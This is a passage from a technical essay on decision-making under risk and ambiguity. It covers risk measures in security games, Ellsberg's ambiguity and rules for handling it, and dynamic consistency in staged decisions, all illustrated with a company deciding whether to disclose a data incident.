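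In the server game, the procedure ends after the first step because only the coin toss limits the chance of losing 40 million to 30%. This guarantee holds for any attack, whether or not the attacker follows the same reasoning. It may be enough for a defender concerned mainly with the worst loss.

The procedure gives the attacker no reason to keep to his own half of the solution, since he can still gain by always attacking server 1. Rass and colleagues answer that the manager would notice and start guarding server 1, which would leave the attacker worse off at the level that matters most to him. Their definition therefore allows a profitable change of strategy as long as the opponent could punish it at a more important level. This is plausible when the same players meet repeatedly and can see what the other does, but much less so when an intruder attacks once or the defender cannot see him,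 which is the situation the method was meant for.

### Dividing the losses into segments

Bürgin instead extends an idea by Ali Alshawish. He divides the range of losses into segments and calculates how much each one contributes to the mean loss. With a boundary at 30 million, if the defender guards the wrong server, the lower segment contributes 2.7 million and the upper one 20 million. The players then treat the segments as separate objectives. In a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no player can improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

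A Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists. Lloyd Shapley and Fred Rigby showed in 1959 that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary games in which each player combines the objectives into a weighted sum. An analyst can therefore find one by choosing any weights and solving the resulting game by standard methods.

But the guarantee is weak, because different weights can lead to very different strategies. If both players weight the two segments equally, the manager guards server 1 on 53.5% of nights. If both give the upper segment less than about 9% of the lower segment's weight, she always guards server 2, the attacker always chooses server 1, and the company has a 50% chance of losing 40 million. Both results are Pareto-Nash equilibria. When Bürgin tried 10,000 sets of weights on each of several random games, he also found equilibria that were far apart.

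Someone therefore has to choose the weights, which amounts to choosing a disutility curve. The sum of the weighted contributions equals the expected disutility when the disutility of each loss is its size multiplied by the weight of its segment. This curve jumps wherever the weight changes, so a loss of 30.1 million could count as far worse than one of 29.9 million. With a smooth curve, the priorities would be the same but there would be no jumps.

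### Games with coherent risk measures

Players who use expected shortfall face a different obstacle. A coin toss between two equally good options can have a higher expected shortfall than either option, as it did for Secret and a sure loss of 32.2 million. A player may therefore have two best replies and prefer either one to any mixture of them, but Nash's proof requires every mixture of best replies to be a best reply.

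Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, avoid the obstacle by changing the order of the calculation. They assume the players have a finite set of data samples, each giving the payoffs for every combination of actions under one set of outside conditions. A player first averages over everyone's random choices within each sample, then applies the risk measure to these averages. The measures they study include expected shortfall combined with the mean, and the mean adjusted by a multiple of the absolute semideviation.

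With this order, a player's score changes continuously with the strategies, and mixing equally good strategies never worsens the score. An earlier theorem by Qu and colleagues then guarantees an equilibrium whenever expected payoffs stay within fixed limits, as they always do with finite data.

Under this calculation, mixing can even remove all risk. In one of Gangwani and Sinha's examples, each of two pure actions earns 1 in a different one of two equally likely conditions and 0 in the other. Subtracting the semideviation from the mean gives each action a score of 0.25. Choosing between them by coin toss earns an average of 0.5 in both conditions, so it scores 0.5. Yet someone who plays once will receive either 0 or 1. The calculation suits a defender who divides her effort among several places or repeats her choice many times under the same conditions. It understates the risk of a single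 decision like the company's, because the result of the coin toss is then part of the risk.

Finding the equilibria can take a lot of computation. Gangwani and Sinha prove that finding even an approximate one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary two-player games that need not be zero-sum. One of their methods writes the conditions for an equilibrium as a system of equations and inequalities, but the system grows with the number of samples and is nonlinear even for two players. Another searches only strategies that use a few actions per player, since they prove that some approximate equilibria have this form. For large data sets, they adjust the strategies gradually, using a small random batch of samples at each step.

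### When the attacker can watch the defender first

An attacker can often study the defences before acting. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower observes it and responds. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) lets each player use any convex risk measure, including the entropic measure, which corresponds to an exponential disutility curve. Players again average over their random choices before they apply the measure.

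An equilibrium always exists if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, but an attacker has no reason to do so. In ordinary Stackelberg games, the leader can often solve this by changing her strategy very slightly, so that the reply she wants becomes the follower's only best reply. Sinha shows that this can fail with risk measures. In one example, both players value a payoff distribution at its mean minus its semideviation, and the leader does best if the follower plays each of two actions half the time. He is willing to do so only when he is indifferent between all mixtures, and after any small change in her strategy he chooses one action every time.

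Sinha gives two conditions that together prevent this. First, the follower's measure must strictly favour mixing whenever two strategies have different risks. Second, the actions that tie for best must have sufficiently different payoffs across the samples. The follower then has exactly one best reply, which changes continuously with the leader's strategy. The entropic measure always satisfies the first condition, but expected shortfall and the other coherent measures never do, because doubling the stakes doubles their value.

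Even under these conditions, computing an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every such game unless P = NP. Ordinary two-player Stackelberg games, by contrast, can be solved with one linear program for each of the follower's actions. The constants in the proof only cover errors of up to about 0.000025 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, so the result does not rule out fast methods that are accurate enough for practical use.

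Sinha tested an exact mathematical program and a faster gradient method on artificial security games, with a limit of one hour per game. The two produced similar results on small and medium-sized games, and neither was consistently better on the largest ones. The gradient method has a proven error bound only if it finds the global optimum, which it may not find.

He also used data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon to model rangers protecting wildlife. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the rangers' best response was to redistribute their patrols. A plan that accounted for the players' attitudes to risk could give the rangers a better result than one that ignored them. But the model generated the attackers' responses, so the experiment does not show how real poachers would respond to the new patrols.

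## Choosing when the loss distribution is itself uncertain

In all these games, the players knew the loss distribution for each pair of actions. In practice an analyst has to estimate it, often from a few opinions, and two estimates from the same opinions can lead to opposite rankings.

### Fifteen ratings and two verdicts

Rass and colleagues give an example in which 15 experts rated the risk of two security systems, called scenarios 1 and 2. The experts used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher scores are worse.

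| Scenario | Ratings, highest first | Average | Ratings of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9, 9, 7.9, 7.1, 6.4 | 8.2 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8.7, 8.5, 8.2, 7.9, 7.4 | 8.7 | 7 of 9 |

Rass and colleagues first grouped the ratings into low, medium and high, with high starting at 8. Scenario 1 has the smaller share of high ratings, so the tail order ranks it as safer. The plain averages also favour scenario 1.

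They then smoothed the ratings with small bell curves, a method called kernel density estimation. A common rule of thumb set the curves' standard deviation, or bandwidth, at 0.798 for scenario 1 and 0.346 for scenario 2. The wider curves gave scenario 1 the heavier upper tail, so the tail order now ranked scenario 2 as safer.

Rass and colleagues defend the second verdict. They consider it reasonable to penalise scenario 1 for its greater uncertainty, since it has fewer ratings than scenario 2. They also see the probability that smoothing adds beyond the observed ratings as an allowance for zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws unknown to the defenders.

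But the number of ratings explains little of the difference. The rule of thumb makes the bandwidth proportional to the spread of the ratings divided by the fifth root of their number. The middle half of the ratings covers 1.7 points for scenario 1 and 0.8 points for scenario 2. With nine ratings and the same spread, scenario 1 would still have a bandwidth of 0.74.

The allowance for zero-day exploits also relies on impossible scores, above the scale's maximum of 10. If the analyst cuts both curves off at 10, scenario 1 is safer again, because its density there is 0.18, compared with 0.29 for scenario 2. Scenario 2 becomes safer only if she extends the curves past about 10.5.

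The ranking based on grouped ratings also depends on where the high group starts. If it started at 9 instead of 8, high ratings would make up 50% of the ratings for scenario 1 and 44% for scenario 2, so scenario 2 would be safer without any smoothing. There are also too few ratings to show a real difference. If we assigned the ten ratings of 8 or more at random among the 15 experts, scenario 1 would get three or fewer 29% of the time.

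### Ellsberg's urn

Several loss distributions fit ratings like these about equally well. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used the word ambiguity to describe situations where people have little confidence in any one distribution. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning 100 dollars if a randomly drawn ball is red and winning it if the ball is black. She then chooses between winning 100 dollars if the ball is red or yellow and winning it if the ball is black or yellow.

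Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose red in the first case, and black or yellow in the second. No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. In the second, both bets win on yellow, so the choice implies that black is more likely than red. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which yellow should not affect either choice because it gives the same result for both bets in each pair. Both times, though, people chose the bet whose chance of winning they knew.

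Ellsberg put his examples to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Several, including Savage himself, kept their choices even after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. A minority preferred the unknown chances, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

Later evidence for ambiguity aversion is mixed. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve estimated the known chance of winning that people considered as good as an ambiguous bet, and found that ambiguity aversion played only a secondary role. They also note that in some studies of losses, most choices favoured ambiguity. A company therefore can't justify avoiding ambiguity just by claiming that people usually avoid it.

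### Averaging over the candidates

Suppose the manager thinks the chance of a leak is either 2%, with probability three quarters, or 10%, with probability one quarter. The average chance is still 4%. The table gives the mean losses in millions of euros.

| Chance of a leak | Publish | Partial | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.40 | 4.38 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 6.40 | 4.38 | 4.90 |
| 4% (average) | 6.40 | 4.38 | 2.56 |

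Under expected utility, she weights each candidate distribution $P_i$ by its probability $\mu_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, E_{P_i}(d(L))$$

With linear disutility, Secret ranks first. The exact weights have little effect on this ranking, because Partial would rank above Secret only if she gave the 10% figure a probability above 83%.

The main criticism is that this rule ignores how good the evidence is. A manager who has seen 4% of thousands of similar cases leak gets the same ranking as one unsure whether the chance of a leak is 2% or 10%. Defenders of the rule reply that both face a 4% chance of a leak, and that this is all that matters in a single decision. But the rule also requires the second manager to give a weight of three quarters to 2% and one quarter to 10%, which someone with poor evidence may be unable to do.

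The order of averaging also matters for expected shortfall. Averaging Secret's 95% shortfall over the two candidate distributions gives 22.5 million, which is within the company's 30 million, but averaging the distributions first gives a shortfall of 32.2 million.

### Preparing for the worst candidate

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that doesn't use weights, maxmin expected utility. The manager has a set *C* of distributions and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. For losses, she minimises

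$$\max_{P \in C} E_P(d(L))$$

Secret's score is then 4.90 million, so Partial ranks first with 4.38 million. In Ellsberg's urn, the proportion of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds. In the first pair of bets, the lowest chance of winning is one third for red and zero for black. In the second pair, it is one third for red or yellow and two thirds for black or yellow. The rule therefore predicts the common choices, which are red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second.

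Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom so that it applies only when the option mixed into both alternatives gives the same lottery in every state. They add an uncertainty aversion axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, bets on black and on yellow are both ambiguous, but a coin toss between them wins with probability one third whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn.

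The weakened axiom still implies ordinary independence for options without ambiguity, which gives a utility function. Every other option's score is the utility of the unambiguous lottery that the person finds equally good. The axioms imply that adding the same amount to an option's utility in every state adds that amount to its score, doubling the utilities doubles the score, and a mixture scores at least the average of its parts. Any score with these properties is the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. This is the set *C*, and it is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

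The rule has the same form as the dual representation of a coherent risk measure, and it likewise does not weight the distributions by how plausible they are. Partial would rank first even if the manager gave the 10% figure a probability of one in a million. The result depends only on whether the set includes a leak probability above 8.7%, the point at which Secret's mean loss overtakes Partial's.

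This caution can be expensive. Compared with Secret, Partial saves 0.52 million on average if the chance of a leak is 10%, but costs an extra 2.60 million if it is 2%. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best alternative, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here the largest regret is 0.52 million for Secret, 2.60 million for Partial and 4.62 million for Publish. The manager can therefore choose Secret without weighting the candidates.

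Ellsberg's own rule was a compromise between the best estimate and the worst case. The decision-maker picks a best estimate and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 to express her confidence in it. For losses, the score is $\rho$ times the estimated mean plus $1-\rho$ times the worst mean in the set. With 4% as the best estimate, Partial beats Secret only if $\rho$ is below 22%.

### Penalising disagreement between the candidates

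Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights but let people dislike disagreement between the candidates. For losses, the manager minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \phi\big(E_{P_i}(d(L))\big)$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If it gets steeper as losses grow, the less favourable candidates count for more, and as it bends more sharply the ranking approaches that of the maxmin rule.

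With $\phi(x) = x^2$ and linear disutility, the manager finds Secret as bad as an option with a known mean loss of 2.89 million. That is only 0.33 million above Secret's average loss, so the manager still clearly prefers Secret. The manager prefers Partial only when the exponent in $\phi$ exceeds about 12.4. A manager that cautious would find an option whose mean loss is equally likely to be zero or 10 million as bad as one with a known mean loss of 9.45 million.

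Ades and colleagues' 2025 rule for medical guidelines has the same form, because counting the expected harm twice makes $\phi$ two straight lines that meet at zero. Compared with Partial, Secret has an expected benefit of 1.82 million and an expected harm of 0.13 million. Secret would fail the rule only if the manager subtracted the harm more than 14 times instead of once.

Klibanoff and colleagues say a key advantage of their model is that it separates ambiguity from people's attitude to it. The weights $\mu_i$ describe what the manager believes, and $\phi$ describes how she feels about being unsure. The economist Larry Epstein disputed this. To measure $\phi$, the theory uses bets on which distribution is correct and assumes that people treat these bets as ordinary risks, even though they are unsure which distribution is correct. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under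 uncertainty*, mention his exchange with Klibanoff and colleagues as one of the field's continuing debates.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Engineers and operations researchers often start from one estimated distribution $\hat P$ and guard against every distribution close to it. They choose the action *a* that solves

$$\min_a \; \max_{P:\, D(P,\hat P_a)\le \varepsilon} E_P(L)$$

where $\hat P_a$ is the estimate for that action, *D* measures the distance between distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error they want to allow for. This is the maxmin rule with a set built around an estimate.

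*D* can be relative entropy, which the entropic risk measure uses as a penalty. A limit of 0.034 on *D* is just large enough to allow the chance of a leak to rise from 4% to 10%. The table applies this limit to every option and gives the worst mean losses in millions of euros.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Highest chance of a leak | Publish | Partial | Secret | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
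| 0 | 4% | 6.40 | 4.38 | 2.56 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
| 0.034 | 10% | 6.74 | 6.25 | 4.90 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
| 0.2 | 21% | 7.33 | 9.97 | 9.31 | Publish, Secret, Partial |

In the second row, Secret has the same score of 4.90 million as under the maxmin rule, yet it now ranks first. Partial ranked first before only because the manager doubted the chance of a leak but fully trusted the probabilities for Partial. If she allows for similar errors in both, Partial does not rank first at any limit. Publish ranks first once the limit allows a chance of a leak above about 15%. A worst-case analysis can therefore favour an option just because nobody has examined its probabilities closely.

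A limit on relative entropy only allows the probabilities of listed losses to change, so it cannot account for a leak that costs 80 million if that loss is not on the list. A limit on the Wasserstein distance can, because this distance measures how much probability moves and how far it moves along the scale of losses. But if losses have no upper limit, an allowance of 1 million raises every option's worst-case mean loss by exactly 1 million, so the ranking does not change for a company that compares mean losses. The method is more useful to investors, because errors in estimated returns matter more when a position is large, and guarding against them usually leads to more evenly spread portfolios.

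Another approach fixes only a few features of the distribution. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. For a loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest possible 95% expected shortfall is $\mu + 4.36\,\sigma$. This comes to 11.6 million for Publish, 30.7 million for Partial and 35.9 million for Secret.

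This is a mean-risk rule, and it shares that rule's flaw of preferring a sure loss of 10 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of avoiding it. The worst distribution with the gamble's mean and standard deviation includes losses above 10 million, which the manager knows are impossible. She should therefore restrict the set to distributions that respect any limits on the losses she is sure of.

Recent work on games uses the same idea. In 2026, Gangwani and Sinha gave their players coherent risk measures, which are equivalent to taking the worst mean over a range of weights on the data samples. The players therefore guard against unrepresentative samples.

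### How large should the set be?

If the company has records, it can use a confidence interval for the chance of a leak. If 2 of 50 similar secrets leaked, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 13.7%, and the maxmin rule favours Partial. If 20 of 500 leaked, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.1%, and the rule favours Secret. The interval narrows as records accumulate, so the company becomes less cautious only when it has more evidence. But the 95% level is a convention, and records from other companies may not apply to this one.

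Without records, the manager can include every estimate that a competent expert defends. The result then depends on the highest estimate, so one alarmist can determine the company's policy, and an expert who wants a particular option can exaggerate. Averaging the estimates limits any single expert's influence, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each one.

Truman Bewley proposed a more modest rule, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. The larger the set, the fewer options the rule can rank. If the company compares mean losses, it can rule out Publish, which costs more than Secret and Partial whether the chance of a leak is 2% or 10%. It cannot rank Secret against Partial, but the manager at least learns what is worth investigating, which is whether the chance of a leak is above 8.7%.

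The answer matters less to a manager with the quadratic curve $(x/50)^2$. She publishes under both averaging and the maxmin rule, and would prefer Secret only if she were confident that the chance of a leak was below about 2.6%. Before choosing a rule for ambiguity, a company should check whether different rules would change its decision.

### Is it reasonable to avoid ambiguity?

Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 by combining the two pairs of bets with a coin toss. Plan A gives the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. Plan B gives the bet on black for heads and the bet on red or yellow for tails. Someone with the common preferences prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a 50% chance of winning. Ellsberg replied that the coin toss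 changes the decision because it removes the ambiguity that people were trying to avoid.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued more broadly that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as considering irrelevant sunk costs or refusing free information. They also objected that the sets of distributions in these theories bear little relation to beliefs as economists understand them, because there is no useful account of how people should revise these sets.

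One explanation for why people avoid bets with unknown odds is that they misapply a sensible suspicion. In real life, someone who offers such a bet may have arranged the odds in their own favour. People react the same way in laboratory experiments, even though nobody has rigged the urn they are betting on.

Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the odd behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Information remains valuable in itself, but a person may refuse it because she expects it to lead her away from a plan she wants to keep. Sujoy Mukerji, who helped develop the smooth model, argued in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* that many of the criticisms do not apply to newer models. He also thought Ellsberg's urns were a poor guide to why reasonable people might want to take ambiguity into account in real decisions.

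Drechsler argues that ambiguity aversion is permissible when the ambiguity is objective, meaning that it comes from the available evidence rather than from a person's attitude. She extends Savage's framework with a ranking of events by likelihood that does not depend on anyone's preferences. On this view, a manager with 50 records may be more cautious than one with 500, but doesn't have to be.

There is still no agreed replacement for averaging. Gilboa and Marinacci surveyed the alternatives in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), and in the version published in 2013 they judged that none had become as widely accepted as Savage's theory once was.

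Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation suggests that a company should prepare for the worst when an adversary can exploit errors in its estimates. A hacker who has studied the company's defences will look for the weakness that its estimates missed, so the worst distribution in the set may be the most likely one. A whistleblower, however, does not become more likely to talk because the manager is unsure of the probability, so in that case averaging over the distributions with a suitably cautious disutility curve is easier to justify.

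## Decisions taken in stages

A company that keeps an incident secret may have to decide again later, for instance when a journalist asks about it. Under expected utility, the analyst can start with the last decision and work backwards, replacing each uncertain consequence with an equally bad sure loss. The independence axiom justifies this shortcut, which is generally not valid under rules that drop the axiom.

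### Replacing an uncertain consequence with a sure loss

The manager with the quadratic curve did this earlier, when she replaced a leak costing 30 or 50 million euros with a sure loss of 41.2 million, which left Secret's score unchanged.

A manager who uses expected shortfall (ES) cannot do the same. At the 95% level, the random cost of the leak scores 50 million by itself. If she replaces that random cost with a definite 50 million, Secret scores 40.2 million, but the ES of the full distribution is 32.2 million. The square-root distortion has a similar problem. In the earlier example, where a separate problem had a 50% chance of bringing the total loss to 50 million, Secret ranked first when the manager multiplied out the probabilities. If she first replaces Publish and Secret with their own scores of 7.26 and 8.80 million, Publish ranks first, with 37.48 million against 37.93 million for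 Secret.

Rass was looking for a way to value random consequences. Expected utility gives each consequence a value that the analyst can use in every decision. Under ES or the square root, a consequence's value depends on what else might have happened. The tail order satisfies independence, so the analyst can still work backwards and discard the worse option at each later decision. But under the tail order, many uncertain consequences have no equivalent sure loss, so she has to carry their whole distributions forward.

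### A plan the company would abandon

Suppose the 4% chance of a leak arises in two stages. There is a 40% chance that a journalist asks about the incident and, if he does, a 10% chance of a leak. A leak costs the company 40 million. Without one, it loses 1 million. Once the journalist has asked, the company can settle with the affected customers instead of staying silent, for a total cost of 20 million. The table compares silence with settling, before and after he asks.

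| Time of judgement | ES at 90%, silence (€ million) | ES at 90%, settling (€ million) | Expected disutility, silence | Expected disutility, settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 16.6 | 20 | 0.0260 | 0.0642 |
| After the journalist asks | 40 | 20 | 0.0644 | 0.1600 |

If the company uses ES to decide, it plans never to settle, but settles as soon as the journalist asks. At the planning stage, a leak accounts for only four of the worst ten cases in a hundred, but once the journalist has asked, it accounts for all of the worst tenth. The same reversal occurs at every ES level between about 79.5% and 91.8%, and with value at risk at the 95% level.

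The change of mind is expensive. Suppose the company picks the option with the lowest mean loss among those whose ES at the 90% level is within its limit of 30 million. It chooses Secret, expecting to lose 2.56 million on average. When the journalist asks, the ES of staying silent exceeds the limit, so the company settles. It actually faces a 40% chance of losing 20 million, and its mean loss is 8.60 million. Publish would have cost 6.40 million on average, and it second-order dominates the loss the company actually faces.

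Under expected utility, the difference between the two plans in advance is

$$0.4 \times \big[\,0.1\,d(40) + 0.9\,d(1) - d(20)\,\big]$$

because the case in which nobody asks contributes equally to both. The bracket is the difference after the journalist has asked, so the preference cannot reverse, whatever the disutility curve. A director with an exponential curve and an *a* above about 0.11 would settle, but she would have planned to.

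### Hammond's argument for independence

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes a similar example, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used against Allais's choices in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed amount. After drawing a white ball, the player chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Her two possible plans for a white ball produce the options in Allais's first choice if orange pays $1 million, and those in his second choice if it pays nothing. Someone with the common preferences makes different plans in the two cases, but she faces the same decision once she has drawn a white ball, so in one of the cases she will abandon her plan.

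Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued from two requirements. First, if two decision trees offer the same final distributions, a person should choose the same distribution in both. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond's conclusion that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant". Second, at a later decision she should choose as if the tree began there. The company could decide now whether to settle if asked, or wait until the journalist asks. Both trees offer the same final distributions, so the first requirement implies the same choice in each. By the second, the later choice is between a certain loss of 20 million and a 10% chance of losing 40 million. The preference between those two must therefore match the preference between the complete plans. Since the argument works for any amounts and probabilities,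 it yields the independence axiom.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, presents the theory as a way to avoid foreseeable mistakes. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra amount seems small, but then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond proves that a person can avoid such regrets in every finite decision tree exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. These conditions exclude the rank-dependent rules and the maxmin rule for ambiguity. They don't exclude rankings like the tail order, because they don't include continuity, which Hammond has to add to derive expected utility.

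### Machina, McClennen and planning ahead

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the second requirement, which he called consequentialism. In his view, a risk that a person has already run still matters. In a passage that Lotito quotes, he calls such a risk "consumed (or 'borne')" rather than irrelevant. If the manager follows Machina, she still counts the 60% chance that the journalist would not ask, even after he has asked. Silence therefore still scores 16.6 million and settling 20 million, so she keeps to her plan.

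However, her choice now depends on a chance that no longer exists. With ES at the 90% level, a manager who had put the chance of a question at 48% would stay silent, while one who had put it at 50% would settle, even though both now face the same possible losses with the same probabilities. The company would also need to keep its old risk estimates to know what to do next.

McClennen's resolute choice leads to the same behaviour. The manager picks the best plan at the start and follows it even if she later prefers something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences makes little sense. If she values keeping her commitments, her description of the outcomes should already include that. If she cannot deviate, she has no later decision to make. A board can bind itself in this way by signing a contract, but if it only passes a resolution, it can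 vote again.

A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices and considers only plans she will carry out. The manager foresees that she would settle, so she gives Secret an ES of 20 million at the 90% level, compared with 15.8 million for Partial and 10 million for Publish. Her later choices will not surprise her, but she would pay up to 3.4 million in advance for a contract that stopped her from settling. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to lose an option. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a maximiser would also never pay to avoid relevant information, provided she revises her probabilities in the standard way.

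*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that such behaviour need not be irrational if a person's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among her ends, not just means to the outcomes she wants. This may be true of someone who dislikes gambling for its own sake. A company that uses ES to stay solvent cares about the outcomes, so it has less reason to accept the extra cost.

### What the sure-thing principle saves the analyst

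Briggs (2015) shows in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that people with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences can end up with a plan that is worse than an available alternative in every state. The manager who uses ES can make a similar mistake. Suppose the customers offer in advance to settle for 19 million if the journalist ever asks. She refuses, because the ES of this plan is 19 million and the ES of silence is 16.6 million. If he then asks, she settles for 20 million, a million more than the customers offered, and if he doesn't ask, refusing has saved her nothing.

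Briggs also argues that without the sure-thing principle, a decision-maker loses a valuable way to simplify her problems. Suppose one of ten things could happen after the company chooses Secret, and each would require a choice between two responses. Under expected utility, the analyst can consider each situation separately and make ten small comparisons. Under a rule that violates the principle, the best response in one situation can depend on the losses in the others, so in general she has to compare all 1,024 combinations of responses. She would also need to know about losses from unrelated parts of the business.

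Buchak replied that Briggs's argument does not show her theory to be irrational, but she accepted that it highlights some of the theory's drawbacks. These may be tolerable for an individual who makes a few large choices. They matter more in an organisation where different departments handle different risks, because expected utility with an exponential utility curve lets each department decide about its own independent risks without knowing the others' plans.

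### Nested risk measures

Some risk measures are already consistent across stages. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) describes a theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer about such measures. If one is sensitive to every possible loss, and its initial value depends only on the distribution of final losses, it must be of the entropic type, which corresponds to an exponential disutility curve. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that the entropic measure is consistent if risk aversion stays constant over time. With *a* = 0.1, for example, silence after the journalist's question is as bad as a sure loss of 18.65 million. Putting that figure into the first stage gives 11.77 million for Secret, the same as before.

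According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026), among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, only the mean and the worst possible loss can be broken into stages like this with measures of the same kind. They are also the limits of the entropic measure as *a* approaches zero and infinity, respectively.

A company can keep using ES by applying it in nested form. The analyst calculates the ES of each option at the last stage, treats the results as losses, and calculates their ES at the stage before. Nested ES is defined this way, so replacing a later stage with its score is always valid. After the journalist asks, silence scores 40 million and settling scores 20 million, so the company will settle. At the first stage, a 40% chance of losing 20 million gives Secret a nested ES of 20 million, and the company can plan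 on that basis.

If the company couldn't settle, the nested score would be 40 million, compared with an ordinary ES of 16.6 million. ES at the 90% level is the highest mean loss possible when no event may become more than ten times as likely as the manager thinks. The nested version applies that limit separately at each stage, so the chance that the journalist asks can rise from 40% to 100%, and the chance of a leak after he asks can rise from 10% to 100%. Together, these changes raise the overall chance of a leak from 4% to 100%, which is 25 times the manager's estimate.

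With more stages, the caution can become extreme. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a decision-maker who uses nested ES at the 90% level and accepts a sure loss of 4 rather than a plan with a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a one in 10,000 chance of losing 5. The loss of 5 comes after four steps, each with a probability of 10%, so it determines the score at every stage.

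The nested score is also hard to explain to a board because it is not the average of the worst 10% of final losses, and it can change if the analyst splits one stage into two, even when this adds no decision for the company. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) examines how closely consistent measures can approximate an inconsistent one. The tightest upper bound is a nested ES that becomes more conservative over time. Using the mean at one stage gives a lower bound. For Secret without a settlement, this bound is 4.9 million with the mean at the second stage and 16.6 million with the mean at the first.

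Nested ES can fail to penalize waste. Suppose the company plans to settle if the journalist asks, and to throw away 10 million if he doesn't. The nested score is still 20 million, because the worst tenth of cases at the first stage all involve a settlement. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) uses a similar example to show that a plan can be optimal under nested ES at the start but not later. The manager can avoid this by choosing the best action in every case at every stage, even where the choice does not affect the overall score.

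Another repair keeps the original score but changes the ES level between stages. The worst 10% of all cases can make up 25% of the cases in which the journalist asks. So if the manager switches to the 75% level after his question, silence scores 16.6 million and she keeps to her plan. Gagne and Dayan compared this approach with the others in a simulated walk beside a lava pit. The walker could gain 3 by reaching the goal, lose 2 by quitting, or lose 15 by falling in. With an ES level of 82%, the walker who adjusted the level always headed for the goal, the one who kept it fixed set out but turned back after slipping, and the one who used nested ES quit immediately.

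However, adjusting the level means becoming less cautious just when the danger has grown. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, an analyst can construct later risk measures that make any plan consistent, as long as no other plan is uniformly better. So a plan's consistency under some sequence of measures is only weak evidence in its favour.

### Many incidents at once

Pooling brings the score per incident closer to the mean loss under some rules than under others. The table shows the total score for a number of independent incidents divided by that number, assuming that all are kept secret and there are no settlements. The mean loss per incident is always 2.56 million.

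| Rule | 1 incident | 100 incidents | 10,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic disutility | 8.06 | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| Square-root distortion | 8.80 | 3.15 | 2.61 |
| ES at 95% | 32.20 | 4.33 | 2.72 |
| Exponential disutility, *a* = 0.1 | 11.77 | 11.77 | 11.77 |

The first three rules converge on the mean because the standard deviation of the average loss shrinks with the square root of the number of incidents. With 100 incidents, all three rank Secret first, since publishing costs at least 6 million each time.

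The exponential curve never converges, because each incident adds 11.77 million to the total certainty equivalent however many the manager already has. She therefore always prefers to publish. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a colleague who refused an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse one bet at every level of wealth she might reach must refuse all hundred. She would refuse the last bet whatever the results of the first ninety-nine, so she prefers ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning she prefers ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

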